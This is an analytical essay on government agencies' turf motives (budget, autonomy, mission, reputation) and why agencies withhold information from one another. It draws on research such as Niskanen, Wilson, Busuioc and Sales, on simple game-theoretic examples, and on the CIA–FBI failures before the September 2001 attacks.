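Brazil's method of hiring teachers comes closer to random assignment. Applicants sit an exam, and those who score above a cutoff get a job. In *Why Are Bureaucrats More Left-Wing?*, Coyoli, Davies and colleagues (2026) compared applicants who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed. The two groups should be almost identical except that one went to work for the state, so a later difference in their politics is probably an effect of the job. Teachers were well to the left of the average Brazilian, but the job had not moved them there, and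 on some measures it had made them more conservative.

Of these studies, this one has the best design for telling cause from selection, but a teacher's opinions about redistribution are not much like a regulator's opinion about who should own a laboratory. The result still undermines the inference that because people in an agency think alike, the agency made them think that way. If the job forms officials' views, a newcomer will come to share them, but if selection explains them, choosing a different newcomer could change what the agency recommends.

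Research on presidential advisers also suggests that the person matters. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) concluded that advisers' own dispositions systematically affect foreign policy, even after allowing for the leader's. For example, Schub, one of the paper's four co-authors, never found Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's first secretary of state, taking the most aggressive position in a crisis. But the job may matter too. *The Role of Advisors* (2025), a later chapter by the same four scholars, lists an adviser's organisation as one of several influences on how that adviser interprets events, alongside ideology and social surroundings.

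### When agencies cannot check each other

If different agencies know different things, a leader's understanding of a crisis should depend on which agencies the leader hears from and whether they can see each other's information. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) sorts the arrangements between leaders and their diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies into three types. In an integrated system, the agencies advise the leader and can challenge one another. In a siloed system, they report to the leader but do not share information with each other. In a fragmented system, the leader largely excludes them.

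Jost examined China's crises from 1949 to 2012 and concluded that these arrangements help explain most of its miscalculations. He compared two crises under the same leader, Mao Zedong. In 1962, when China feared an invasion by the Nationalists on Taiwan, Mao had an integrated system and handled the crisis well. By 1969, when China clashed with the Soviet Union along their border, he had come to distrust his officials and cut himself off from them, and he misjudged the situation.

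Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) extends the argument to 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro (2025) reviews the book and reports that countries with integrated systems were more likely to achieve their goals in crises. The type of system also predicted crisis decisions better than whether the country was a democracy. In one of the book's cases, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved the 1999 Kargil war against India without a good way to check what the army told him.

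The pattern fits the informational claim, since separating agencies would do little harm if they all knew the same things. Jost goes further and argues that siloed agencies manipulate information to suit their own interests because nobody can contradict them. If they do, that would support the weaker claim too, but a count of failed crises cannot establish that they do this, because a leader would also be misinformed if each agency honestly reported only the part it knew.

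Cause and effect are also hard to separate here. By Jost's own account, leaders choose integrated systems when they do not feel threatened by their officials. A leader with competent and loyal officials might therefore integrate them and also make fewer mistakes, even if integration itself does not reduce mistakes. The comparison involving Mao has the same weakness, because by 1969 the Cultural Revolution had disrupted much more than his advisory system. Applying the categories also takes some judgement. Mastro describes Lyndon Johnson's habit of deciding Vietnam policy over Tuesday lunches as "siloed" in one sentence and as "fragmentation" in the next.

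Mastro's main objection is that Jost treats information as clearer than it is. Jost's cases are meant to show that the bureaucracy already had the information the leader needed, but officials are often wrong or uncertain, and two agencies can interpret the same evidence differently without either distorting it. Leaders may also reject an accurate report because it conflicts with their existing beliefs. A better advisory system would not necessarily fix these problems.

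### What an official's job is evidence of

The informational claim is a safe enough starting assumption about any agency. Its people will notice some parts of a threat sooner than others and will report mostly on those. The weaker claim is worth checking in each case, especially when an agency's own money, staff or tasks are at issue and nobody senior is paying attention. It needs evidence about the particular people involved, such as advice that changes when the same proposal would benefit another agency. The strong claim has failed the best tests available, so an official's job alone doesn't prove a motive.

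Dean Rusk had the Berlin talks on his mind when he resisted the U-2 flights. The talks concerned him because he was Secretary of State, but that does not show that he was protecting the State Department.

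## What agencies protect: budget, autonomy, mission and reputation

An agency's leaders may fight another agency over a task because they want a larger budget or more autonomy, or because they are defending their agency's mission or its reputation, meaning what outsiders think it does well. Any of these motives can produce the same quarrel, but they lead to different choices when someone offers the agency more work.

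Suppose the legislature offers the Materials Institute the job of licensing pipeline welders, with fees that would double its budget. A director who wanted a bigger budget would accept at once. One who valued autonomy would refuse if the Pipeline Regulator had to approve every licence. One devoted to the Institute's mission of testing materials would object that licensing paperwork would crowd out the science. One who worried about reputation would fear that newspapers would name the Institute when a licensed welder's joint failed.

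Taking the job would be seeking turf (trying to gain new tasks and powers), and turning it down would be avoiding turf. The Institute is guarding turf (defending tasks it already has) when it resists the plan to move its test laboratory into the Regulator. "Turf wars" usually refers to seeking and guarding, but avoiding turf can harm the response to a warning just as much. In Flint, for example, federal officials left a known problem largely to the state.

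### The budget-maximising bureau

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed the simplest theory. He argued that an official's salary, power, public reputation and ability to make changes all grow with the agency's total budget, so an economist can treat officials as if they wanted the largest budget they could get. Agencies also offer the legislature a year's work for a year's budget instead of selling their services one at a time, which gives them a monopolist's power to make an all-or-nothing offer.

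In a simplified version of his model, the legislature values the Regulator's *Q*th pipeline inspection of the year at 200 − *Q*, so each is worth 1 less than the one before. Every inspection costs 100.

- The efficient number is the point where one more inspection is worth exactly what it costs: 200 − *Q* = 100, so *Q* = 100. Those inspections are worth 15,000 in total and cost 10,000, which leaves the legislature 5,000 better off.
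- The Regulator can keep expanding until the whole package is worth only what it costs: 200*Q* − *Q*²/2 = 100*Q*, so *Q* = 200. The budget is then 20,000.

The second hundred inspections cost 10,000 and are worth only 5,000, but the gain from the first hundred covers the loss. The legislature ends up as well off as it would be with no inspections, so it has no reason to refuse. Niskanen concluded that an agency could produce up to twice the efficient output. In his own example, costs rise as the agency expands, and it produces 166.7 units where a competitive industry would produce 100. It reaches 200 only if it can pay each supplier the least that supplier would accept. Niskanen developed the theory in a 1971 book, where he concluded that most agencies are too large and grow too fast.

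The model also explains why an agency might guard its turf. If a second agency offers inspections, the legislature can reject the Regulator's package and use the second agency instead. Niskanen therefore expected agencies to favour mergers and restrictions on newcomers, and he wanted legislatures to let agencies compete for each other's work.

Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, disputed the assumption that the agency can impose its preferred package. They examined the range of bargains an agency and a legislature might strike, and showed that an agency can want the biggest possible budget without producing too much. In the inspection example, a legislature that could credibly offer to pay for 100 inspections and no more would get 100. The US Congress has some of this power because it controls appropriations.

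Niskanen admitted that his theory was hard to test. He suggested comparing public agencies with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies, but the Defense Department has no private equivalent. According to *Niskanen Bureaucrats and Politicians*, a set of study notes, he later changed the theory and came to think that officials maximise the discretionary budget, the money left after the agency has paid for its work.

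### Agencies that turn down money

The political scientist James Q. Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy* contains many cases that cannot be explained by the theory that agencies only want bigger budgets. The policy consultant davekasten describes several in a review of the book. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could never "solve" drug trafficking as they could solve a kidnapping. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less supervision by the Pentagon.

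Wilson thought that agency executives often care more about autonomy than about money. Busuioc (2016), in *Friend or Foe?*, quotes some of his advice to them: look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to perform yours, be wary of joint ventures, and avoid new tasks that differ much from the agency's central mission. An executive who followed this advice would fight to keep existing turf, seek new turf only where there was no competitor, and turn down a good deal of work.

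The armed services are the best evidence that agencies value autonomy, because they gave up money in return for freedom. The other cases are less clear. Most food stamp money goes straight to poor families and leaves officials little to spend as they like, so Niskanen's revised theory could also explain why the Agriculture Department would give it up. The FBI's reluctance looks more like concern for its record of solved cases. Wilson's examples rule out the claim that agencies always want more money, but he chose them to make a point, so they don't show how often agencies refuse it.

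One problem with autonomy as an explanation is that almost any refusal can be called a defence of it. In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2009) complained that scholars had not agreed on how to define the concept, let alone measure it. An analyst who explains an agency's behaviour this way should be able to name the outside control the agency was trying to escape.

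### Work at the core and work at the edge

Halperin's idea of "essence" explains some refusals without reference to autonomy. An agency's essence is the dominant view among its people of what its mission is and what skills it requires. In his theory, an agency fights hardest for tasks that belong to its essence and is often indifferent to the rest. It may even try to get rid of a growing task that competes with its core work for people and money.

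An agency that wanted only autonomy would accept a task outside its core if it came with money and freedom, but one devoted to its essence would refuse the task or do it badly. The Social Security Administration came close to doing the latter. In davekasten's retelling of Wilson's account, its staff liked sending pensions to old people and even welcomed evening and weekend opening hours. Then the agency had to decide who was disabled enough to receive benefits, which meant questioning applicants and turning many away. It missed deadlines and morale collapsed.

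An agency can have clear jurisdiction over a danger and still neglect it. People within an agency may also disagree about what its core work is, as the US Navy's aviators, submariners and surface sailors did.

Officials who defend an agency's essence usually believe they are serving the country. Gelb and Halperin (1972), in *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, an article on Washington's unwritten rules, describe how two senior CIA officials persuaded President Kennedy to approve the Bay of Pigs invasion. They assured him that if the landing failed, the invaders could escape to nearby mountains and fight as guerrillas. Fewer than a third of the invaders had any guerrilla training, and a nearly impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. The false assurance alone does not show the officials' motive, because someone who sincerely believed in the operation would have had as much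 reason to give it as someone who cared only about the CIA.

### Europol, Frontex and who gets the credit

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made reputation central to the study of agencies. He defines a reputation, as Busuioc quotes him, as a set of beliefs about an organisation's "unique or separable capacities, roles, and obligations", held by the audiences it depends on. An agency with a strong reputation can win autonomy from the politicians it answers to, because they find it useful to defer to it. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) opens with Gifford Pinchot, the Agriculture Department's chief forester, who in 1905 defeated Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives and perhaps the most powerful politician in the country.

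The word "unique" in Carpenter's definition connects reputation to turf. If two agencies do the same job equally well, neither can claim to be indispensable. Busuioc inferred that an agency will cooperate when doing so helps it perform its core tasks and does not create a competitor for the credit. She tested this on two European Union agencies that depend on national authorities and cannot compel them to help. Europol collects and analyses information from national police forces. Frontex coordinates joint operations at the EU's external borders. Both work in areas where governments are protective of their sovereignty, so one might expect both to meet resistance.

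Police forces were reluctant to give Europol information and seldom involved it in joint investigations. Busuioc, drawing on documents and 21 interviews with people from or working with the two agencies, argues that this is because police officers build their careers on solving cases at home. One interviewee said that the hero in law enforcement is "the guy who solves the case", and a force that hands over its names and telephone numbers may later see Europol announce the arrest. Europol publicised its successes to win the police over, but this may have made them more reluctant, since each success could look like a case that a national force had lost.

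Border guards worked much more willingly with Frontex. Many European countries have abolished checks at the borders between them, so someone who enters through Greece may later apply for asylum in Sweden or Germany. Border authorities therefore benefit from helping their neighbours. When Busuioc did her research, Frontex had no border guards of its own. A national official said of working with it that "you're always in charge yourself". The host country led each operation, with officers lent by other countries, and no outsider could take it over.

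The police had legitimate worries too. Some feared that sharing information would expose an undercover operation, and others that Europol would find links to so many countries that they could never close the case. Much of the testimony about police jealousy came from Europol's own staff, who had an interest in blaming someone else. The best evidence for rivalry is that the police did share information with one another. Busuioc, citing a 2008 House of Lords report, writes that up to 80 per cent of exchanges between national liaison offices bypassed Europol's formal systems. A wish to control who sees the data might explain this pattern, because a force that deals directly with another can choose what to send in each case. A general legal bar on sharing or a dislike of paperwork from abroad would not explain it.

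Border guards also had a material reason to cooperate, since a country under pressure received extra staff and money, so a budget theory would predict cooperation too. To separate the effect of reputation from such material incentives, Busuioc looked at a proposal to give Frontex its own guards. If reputation was the cause, cooperation should worsen once Frontex could take credit for operations. National officials already opposed the plan, and one predicted that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex". Their opposition supports the reputation theory, though it shows only what they expected, not how they would act. The EU has since given Frontex its own uniformed officers, so researchers can now check whether cooperation has worsened. Zhong notes in *A principal agent analysis of inter agency cooperation in EU border management* that there is still rather little research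 on how EU agencies cooperate with each other.

### The FBI and the CIA after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, American politicians wanted the FBI to become primarily a counterterrorism agency. Roberts (2009), in *How Security Agencies Control Change*, concluded that the FBI resisted the full extent of this change with its long-term responsibilities in mind. The FBI employed 1,013 people in intelligence jobs in fiscal year 2001 and 1,164 in early 2004, a rise of 15 per cent. By comparison, its number of intelligence officers had more than quadrupled between 1992 and 2000. These figures are a rough measure because they leave out any criminal investigators the FBI moved to terrorism cases.

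During the same period the FBI took over some investigations of terrorist financing from the customs service, under an agreement that the White House negotiated, so it gained turf while resisting a new mission. A budget theory does not easily explain the resistance, since counterterrorism was the work politicians most wanted to support. Roberts explains it by autonomy, but essence fits both the resistance and the takeover, because tracing money and building a prosecution are traditional FBI work, while watching for plots that may never lead to a trial is not. Some of the reluctance may also have been honest doubt about what the FBI could do. It could not close training camps abroad, and one agent compared putting it in charge of stopping al-Qaeda to telling it after Pearl Harbor to "go to Tokyo and arrest the Emperor".

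The CIA also resisted major reorganisation despite a broad consensus that it was needed, helped by its control over information and covert operations. Roberts judged the CIA less autonomous than the FBI because so much of its work was analysis and administration that it never developed a single, independent outlook.

### What each motive predicts about a warning

None of these theories is mainly about warnings, so the predictions below are inferences from them. Each row shows one motive in isolation, though real agencies rarely have only one.

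| Motive | On finding a danger in another agency's field | On receiving a warning about its own field |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Publicises the danger if it can ask for money to study it; otherwise has little reason to spend staff time on it | Welcomes a warning that justifies a larger budget; disputes one that would move money to the sender |
| Autonomy | Passes the finding on if that ends its involvement; hesitates if a joint task force or outside review would follow | Acts alone if it can; resists a remedy that gives the sender or anyone else a say in its work |
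| Mission | Sends the finding on without following it up, or fails to see that it matters | Acts quickly if the danger concerns its core work; neglects it if the task is at the edge, even when the law is clear |
| Reputation | Shares the finding if it will get credit, or blame for silence; holds back if the recipient would take the credit | Acts visibly if a failure would be public; disputes a warning that implies it missed something |

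## Why agencies withhold information from one another

Sharing information can cost an agency something even when the public gains from it. Sales (2010), in *Share and Share Alike*, built a general explanation of withholding on this conflict. Sales is a law professor who had worked on information sharing at the US Justice and Homeland Security departments. He compares intelligence agencies to firms that sell their reports to a single customer, the president, who pays in money, prestige and attention. His argument runs as follows:

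1. Intelligence agencies seek influence over senior policymakers, and autonomy. Information that nobody else has helps with both.
2. Sharing it lets a rival take the credit for a breakthrough or take over the operation.
3. The president and Congress want agencies to share but cannot easily see what an agency has held back.
4. Agencies therefore share too little.

### Objections to the argument

Sales's main evidence that agencies seek influence is their competition for limited space in the President's Daily Brief, a digest of intelligence that the president receives every morning. Analysts regard getting an item in as a crowning achievement, and agencies try to crowd out each other's reports. Sales calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows that people compete for the president's attention, but not that they would let an attack happen to get it. Influence also doesn't always depend on secrecy.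 Academics compete for grants and prestige, as Sales points out, yet they send one another their work because citations help their careers.

To show why a rival's gain matters, Sales imagines the CIA and the FBI considering whether to swap information. A private firm would agree to a swap whenever it gained anything. But Sales thinks influence is almost a zero-sum game, because a president who listens more to one agency listens less to the other. The CIA should therefore agree only if it would gain more than the FBI. If the FBI would gain more, the CIA would refuse, even though both agencies would write better reports. In practice, neither agency can work out these gains in advance because neither has seen the other's files, and Sales thinks cautious officials avoid the risk.

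This condition would rule out any swap between two agencies that knew both values, because by the same reasoning the FBI would agree only if *C* were greater than *B*. Yet Sales himself describes agencies as bartering data, for example border records for visa records. Influence therefore can't be entirely zero-sum, and some exchanges must leave both sides better off.

The fear of losing an operation is easier to document. In October 1942, officers of the CIA's predecessor broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, sent agents to arrest them, who arrived with lights and sirens on. Sales also imagines a Russian spy at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The CIA would want to feed the spy false information to pass to Moscow, while the FBI would want a public trial, so whichever agency found the spy first would have a reason not to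 tell the other. But officials could sincerely disagree about how to handle a spy, and someone senior to both agencies could settle the matter. An agency can also share information with conditions attached. For example, US intelligence agencies often mark documents so that recipients may not pass them on without the originator's permission.

A principal can't easily detect withholding because knowledge of who has shared what is scattered across the agencies. In 2004 Congress created a programme manager for information sharing, whose powers Sales describes as "weak to the point of nonexistence". A rival agency is better placed to notice withholding, but it often doesn't know what to ask for.

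An agency that fears being reorganised after a disaster has a reason to share information. After the 2001 attacks, for example, Congress placed a new director of national intelligence above the CIA. Sales replies that the harm from a reorganisation is spread across the whole workforce, while an official who shares something that then leaks takes the blame alone. That official would also gain little if sharing helped, since government pay depends mostly on seniority. In the 1990s an FBI supervisor warned that sharing could be a "career stopper". Sales's argument is more convincing for a junior analyst than for the head of an agency, who has more to lose in a reorganisation.

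Whether agencies share too little also depends on what they should share, and Sales assumes that more sharing is generally good. According to the Federation of American Scientists, FBI director Robert Mueller told Congress that the bureau received well over 100 feeds of criminal and terrorist data and that its analysts found the volume a great challenge. The MacArthur Foundation's *Why Intelligence Sharing Can't Always Make Us Safer* argues that decision-makers in day-to-day operations may need information before other intelligence agencies do, and that circulating it among the agencies first to produce a finished report can therefore be a form of hoarding. These are good objections to sharing everything with everyone, but they barely apply to sending a specific warning to the one agency that can act on it.

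### When withholding pays

Suppose an agency learns of a plot. If it keeps the information to itself, it will stop the plot with probability 0.4 and earn credit worth 10. If it shares, the probability rises to 0.7, but the agency gets only half the credit. It earns no credit if the plot succeeds. Its leaders also value stopping the plot for its own sake, by an amount *v* in the same units as the credit. The expected values are:

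- keeping: 0.4(10 + *v*) = 4 + 0.4*v*
- sharing: 0.7(5 + *v*) = 3.5 + 0.7*v*

The agency withholds when 0.5 is greater than 0.3*v*, that is, when *v* is below about 1.7. Withholding raises the plot's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6.

The agency's leaders may withhold information even if they care about stopping the plot, but only if they care much more about credit than about safety. If stopping the plot were worth even 2 to them, a fifth of the value of full credit, they would share the information. So if the agencies would split the credit evenly, Sales's argument applies only to rather cynical officials. It is more plausible if the agency expects less than half the credit.

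| Credit the agency receives if it shares and the plot fails | It withholds when *v* is below |
|---|---|
| 10 (both agencies get full credit) | never withholds |
| 6 | never withholds |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 |
| 0 (the other agency gets it all) | 13.3 |

The agency breaks even at a credit of about 5.7, because 0.7 × 5.7 is roughly the 4 it can expect from working alone. Making the credit more valuable does not help if the split stays the same. If full credit were worth 20 and half credit 10, the agency would withhold information whenever *v* was below 3.3.

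Blame has the opposite effect. If the leaders expect blame worth *b* whenever the plot succeeds, whether or not they shared, then *b* adds to *v*, and they withhold only when *v* + *b* is below 1.7. This could be enough to make sharing worthwhile for an agency that expects a thorough inquiry after any disaster.

*Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) cites a real example of a badly designed rule for assigning credit, from James Q. Wilson's research on the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The agency gave its regional offices money for undercover drug purchases based on their arrests. But a trafficking network might bring heroin from Mexico to Detroit and sell it in Boston or New York, giving six regions an interest in the same case. An office that passed on its leads risked losing the credit and, its staff believed, the money that went with it. Agents therefore arrested mostly street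 dealers, although most agents would have preferred bigger cases. The agency later set up task forces across regions, but regional offices were reluctant to lend their best people. All these offices belonged to a single agency, so placing rivals in the same organization doesn't by itself remove the incentive to withhold information.

### The "Turf Wars" model

The example fixes the two probabilities and the split of credit. A more complete model would derive them from each agency's ability and effort. Herrera and Ting, in *Turf Wars*, built an early version for government agencies, in which one agency has jurisdiction over an issue and decides whether to involve others. The agencies compete for a fixed prize, and each knows only its own ability, so the first agency's decision to share may reveal something about its ability. In the later version with Reuben, both agencies know each other's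 ability, and the prize grows with what they achieve.

In the later model, the agency with jurisdiction, called the originator, first decides whether to keep the project, hand it over completely or share it. Each agency that now has jurisdiction then decides whether to work, at a cost *k*. An agency that works produces output equal to its ability, which is between 0 and 1. The originator's ability is *a* and its partner's is *b*. Both agencies care about the result, so each receives *m* for every unit of total output. One of them also wins a prize worth β per unit. If they share the project and both work, the originator wins with probability (*a* − *b* + 1)/2, so the abler agency is more likely to win.

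When both would work, the originator's choice is between:

- keeping: (*m* + β)*a* − *k*
- sharing: *m*(*a* + *b*) + β(*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b* + 1)/2 − *k*

Subtracting one from the other shows that sharing is better when

*mb* > β[*a*(1 − *a*) − *b*(1 − *b*)]/2.

The left side is what the partner's work is worth to the originator. The right side is how much of the prize the originator can expect to give up by sharing. For a given partner, the right side is largest when *a* is 0.5, so an originator of middling ability has the most to lose. A very able originator will probably win the prize anyway, and a weak one would have achieved little alone. Herrera and colleagues call it a turf war when the originator keeps a project that would have been better shared.

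In this model, if the prize is too small, neither agency thinks the work is worth the effort. A larger prize gets both to work, but raising it further makes some originators exclude a partner they need, which can reduce the organisation's chances of success.

### Testing the model in a laboratory

Herrera, Reuben and Ting tested these predictions on 192 people at Columbia University in 2013. Participants played 60 rounds in pairs, which were randomly redrawn each round, and received the earnings from one randomly chosen round. The instructions did not mention agencies or turf. The partner's ability was always 0.95, while the originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers varied the prize from 15 to 95 per cent of the total reward, and changed *m* to keep that total constant. To reduce the effect of players' attitudes to risk, they divided the prize in proportion to each player's chance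 of winning instead of giving it all to one winner.

The model predicts that an originator with ability 0.75 will share when the prize makes up 80 per cent of the reward, because sharing earns it about 51 points and withholding earns 37. When the prize makes up 95 per cent, withholding earns the originator 58 points and sharing only 42, so it should exclude the partner, even though the two together would earn about 206 points by sharing and 65 otherwise.

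The participants did almost exactly this. Originators with ability 0.75 kept the project at most 8 per cent of the time at the three lower prizes and 84 per cent at the highest. Those with low or high ability kept it at most 9 per cent of the time at any prize. Pairs earned 89 per cent of the most any pair in the experiment could earn when the model predicted cooperation, but 31 per cent when it predicted a turf war. At the highest prize, pairs with an originator of middling ability did worse than pairs with one of low ability.

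The experiment is good evidence that people who face these rewards will exclude a useful partner, even without any history of rivalry or loyalty to an institution. But the researchers set the rewards themselves, so the experiment can't show that real agencies face similar ones. The participants also knew their partner's ability exactly, whereas an agency with a secret often can't tell who could use it.

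Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013), in *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*, studied information sharing through a two-player game, with the FBI and the CIA in mind. Each player received part of a small database and could earn a bonus for working out all of it correctly. Sharing an entry cost a dollar, and players could also send false ones. Under one rule, both players earned the bonus if either succeeded, while under the other, only the first to succeed earned it. The researchers concluded that competition made performance worse. They also found that players shared more when each started with less information, which suggests that governments may discourage sharing if they respond to intelligence failures by collecting more.

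### Next year's budget

The worked example ends once the plot has failed or succeeded, but real agencies must also consider how sharing will affect their next budget. Tai, in *Interagency Information Sharing with Resource Competition*, models this with two agencies and a principal who divides support between them according to how capable they seem. The principal benefits when they share information. After seeing what each agency produces in the first period, the principal can change the division for the next. Each agency wants the other's information but also wants the larger share of support. Tai finds that cooperation is easier in the last period than in any earlier one.

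In the worked example, suppose that helping a rival look more capable would reduce the agency's next budget by an amount worth 1. The value of sharing then falls to 2.5 + 0.7*v*, and the agency withholds whenever *v* is below 5 rather than below 1.7. In the last period there is no later budget to protect, so the threshold returns to 1.7.

Tai's result runs against the familiar idea that people cooperate because they expect to meet again and stop when they know they won't. Both effects could operate at once, since an agency might share information hoping for something in return and still worry about its budget. Because government agencies seldom reach a last period in their dealings, Tai's model suggests that sharing should be easiest when a budget is settled for years ahead and hardest when a principal is about to decide which of two agencies should grow.

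### Changing the rewards

Most of the remedies Sales discusses would change one of the terms in the example. He presents them as options and does not endorse any.

The most direct remedy is to give the originator more of the credit. Intelligence reports already cite other agencies in footnotes, but agencies still withhold information, so Sales infers that footnotes are not enough. Naming the originator as co-author would give it more credit, but not if ten agencies contributed. With ten equal shares, each agency in the example would receive 1 instead of 5 and would withhold whenever *v* was below 11. Sales also considers letting agencies sell information to one another for cash. But the buyer would have to put a price on something it hadn't seen, and Congress has already shown that it dislikes such schemes by stopping a Pentagon plan for a futures market in terrorist attacks.

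A government could reduce the reward for withholding information. Sales suggests barring a report from the President's Daily Brief unless it has been made available to other agencies. Analysts who want to reach the president would then have to share. The rule would have less effect on an agency that expected to get credit for an arrest. It would also create a central store of secrets for spies to target, although Sales thinks a searchable index of short summaries would be safer.

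Fines would work in the example if they were certain enough. An expected penalty of 0.5 would make even an agency with *v* = 0 indifferent between keeping and sharing. If the programme manager caught one case in ten, the fine would have to be 5, and if one in a hundred, 50. Sales therefore proposes letting agencies bring complaints against rivals that refuse to share. But cash rewards for successful complaints might encourage frivolous ones, and a powerful agency could ask the president to overrule the manager.

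Other remedies would reduce the personal risk to officials who decide whether to share. Congress could replace criminal penalties with penalties on agencies, or state more clearly what the law allows. The Justice Department could give officials a legal opinion to rely on. Managers could also base promotions partly on how often other agencies cite an analyst, so that sharing would help an analyst's career as it does an academic's.

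Herrera and colleagues suggest a minimum standard below which nobody gets the prize. An organisation might, for example, threaten to fill a senior post from outside if none of its own candidates did well enough. An agency that couldn't reach the standard alone would need a partner, but a weak agency might stop trying. Their model also supports moving some of the reward from the winner to everyone who contributed, as long as enough competition remains to make people work.

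Ordering agencies to share does not by itself change any of these rewards. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a theoretical study of financial institutions, found in simulations that compulsory sharing alone did barely better than no sharing. Compulsory sharing did much better when the rules also compensated institutions for the cost of reporting truthfully. Banks compete for profits, so the result may not carry over to agencies, but it supports Sales's doubts about the orders that Congress and the president issued after 2001.

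Sales rejects the simplest remedy, which is to treat all intelligence as common property and give the agency that found it no special credit. This would make sharing the better choice in the example whenever *v* was above zero, but the example begins after the agency has discovered the plot. If its rivals would benefit just as much from the discovery, the agency's leaders might put less money and effort into looking. A credit rule has to reward both finding information and sharing it, and these aims conflict.

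### Other reasons for withholding

Sales accepts that sharing information is sometimes wrong. A report may be so detailed that any reader could identify the spy who supplied it. The agency that produced it can usually remove those details and send the conclusion, as long as the conclusion alone doesn't point to the source. Officials who only want to protect a source should be as willing to do this for a rival as for anyone else with the same security clearance.

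Privacy and secrecy laws can also prevent sharing. The US Privacy Act restricts what agencies may do with personal records, although it allows "routine uses" that they have announced in advance. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. Officials who regret such a restriction would probably ask for a legal opinion, announce a new routine use or request a change in the law, so those who never try any of these may welcome the restriction.

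If incompatible computers or radios are what stops agencies from sharing information, they should block trivial messages as well as important ones, in both directions, and a telephone call should get round them in an emergency. But agencies' protection of their turf may itself cause the incompatibility. The American armed services were unable to communicate with one another during operations in Lebanon and Grenada in the early 1980s, which Herrera and colleagues connect with the autonomy that a 1947 law had left the services.

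When an agency withholds information, it is sometimes unclear whether it is guarding its turf or protecting a source. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security won an exemption from new sharing rules for data on weak points in chemical plants and other critical infrastructure. Sales thinks the department may have wanted to be the only agency able to advise the president on the subject, but he also notes that companies supply much of this data voluntarily and might stop if competitors could see it. The FBI may also promise MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, not to pass its information to other American agencies. If MI5 asked for the promise, the FBI is probably protecting a source, but if the FBI proposed it, rivalry is more likely.

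Knowing who else did not receive information can help explain why an agency withheld it. Citing eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that sharing on Iran and other threats had slowed and in some cases temporarily stopped. The problems emerged amid deep tensions between the CIA and the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Those tensions suggest a turf war, but sharing with Congress slowed too. Congress does not compete with either office for the president's attention, so that part of the slowdown may have had more to do with avoiding oversight.

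## The September 2001 attacks: rivalry, legal rules or routine?

On September 11, 2001, members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had known since January 2000 that al-Mihdhar was an al-Qaeda suspect with a visa for the United States, but FBI headquarters did not learn of the visa until August 2001. Because the 9/11 Commission, which published its report in 2004, and the Justice Department's inspector general both reconstructed those 19 months in detail, the case is unusually good for testing whether rivalry causes agencies to withhold information from each other.

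### The visa and the unsent cable

In early January 2000, US intelligence agencies were tracking al-Mihdhar on his way to meet other al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. The CIA obtained a photocopy of his passport, which contained the visa. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit tried to send this information to FBI headquarters, but a CIA desk officer told him not to send the cable. Several hours later, the same officer drafted a cable for CIA offices only, in which she wrote that the FBI had received the visa documents. She later admitted that she had not shared them and could not identify who had told her that someone else had. The 9/11 Commission found nobody who claimed to have shared them.

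According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), CIA staff did brief FBI employees about al-Mihdhar in person around this time, but nobody recorded the briefings where other FBI staff could find them.

The CIA lost track of al-Mihdhar in Bangkok, and on January 15 he and al-Hazmi entered the United States. The CIA had not put al-Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted an embassy or a border inspector. In March, the Bin Ladin unit received a cable about al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Several people opened the cable, but none acted on it.

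The FBI then also missed a chance. In San Diego, the two men lodged with an FBI informant, who mentioned his new boarders to his handler. The handler learned their first names and asked nothing more. Al-Mihdhar left for Yemen in June 2000.

### Second chances in 2001

In October 2000, al-Qaeda bombed an American warship, the USS *Cole*, in Yemen. In January 2001, a source shared by the CIA and the FBI was 90 per cent certain that a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, a senior al-Qaeda figure who had helped direct the bombing. The identification connected al-Mihdhar to a major FBI investigation, but the CIA did not tell the FBI or resume its own search for al-Mihdhar.

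In May 2001, a CIA official on loan to the FBI reread the old cables because he was worried about where al-Qaeda might strike next. The cables mentioned the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, but the official, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "John", was thinking about Malaysia and did not check whether anyone was in the United States.

His questions led to a meeting in New York on June 11. "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. The agents asked why the men had been photographed and put under surveillance. Jane knew al-Mihdhar's name and had some reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, but she believed she was not allowed to share the reports with criminal investigators. "Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about the visa, al-Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad. Nobody asked him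 what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later explained that he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Al-Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on July 4.

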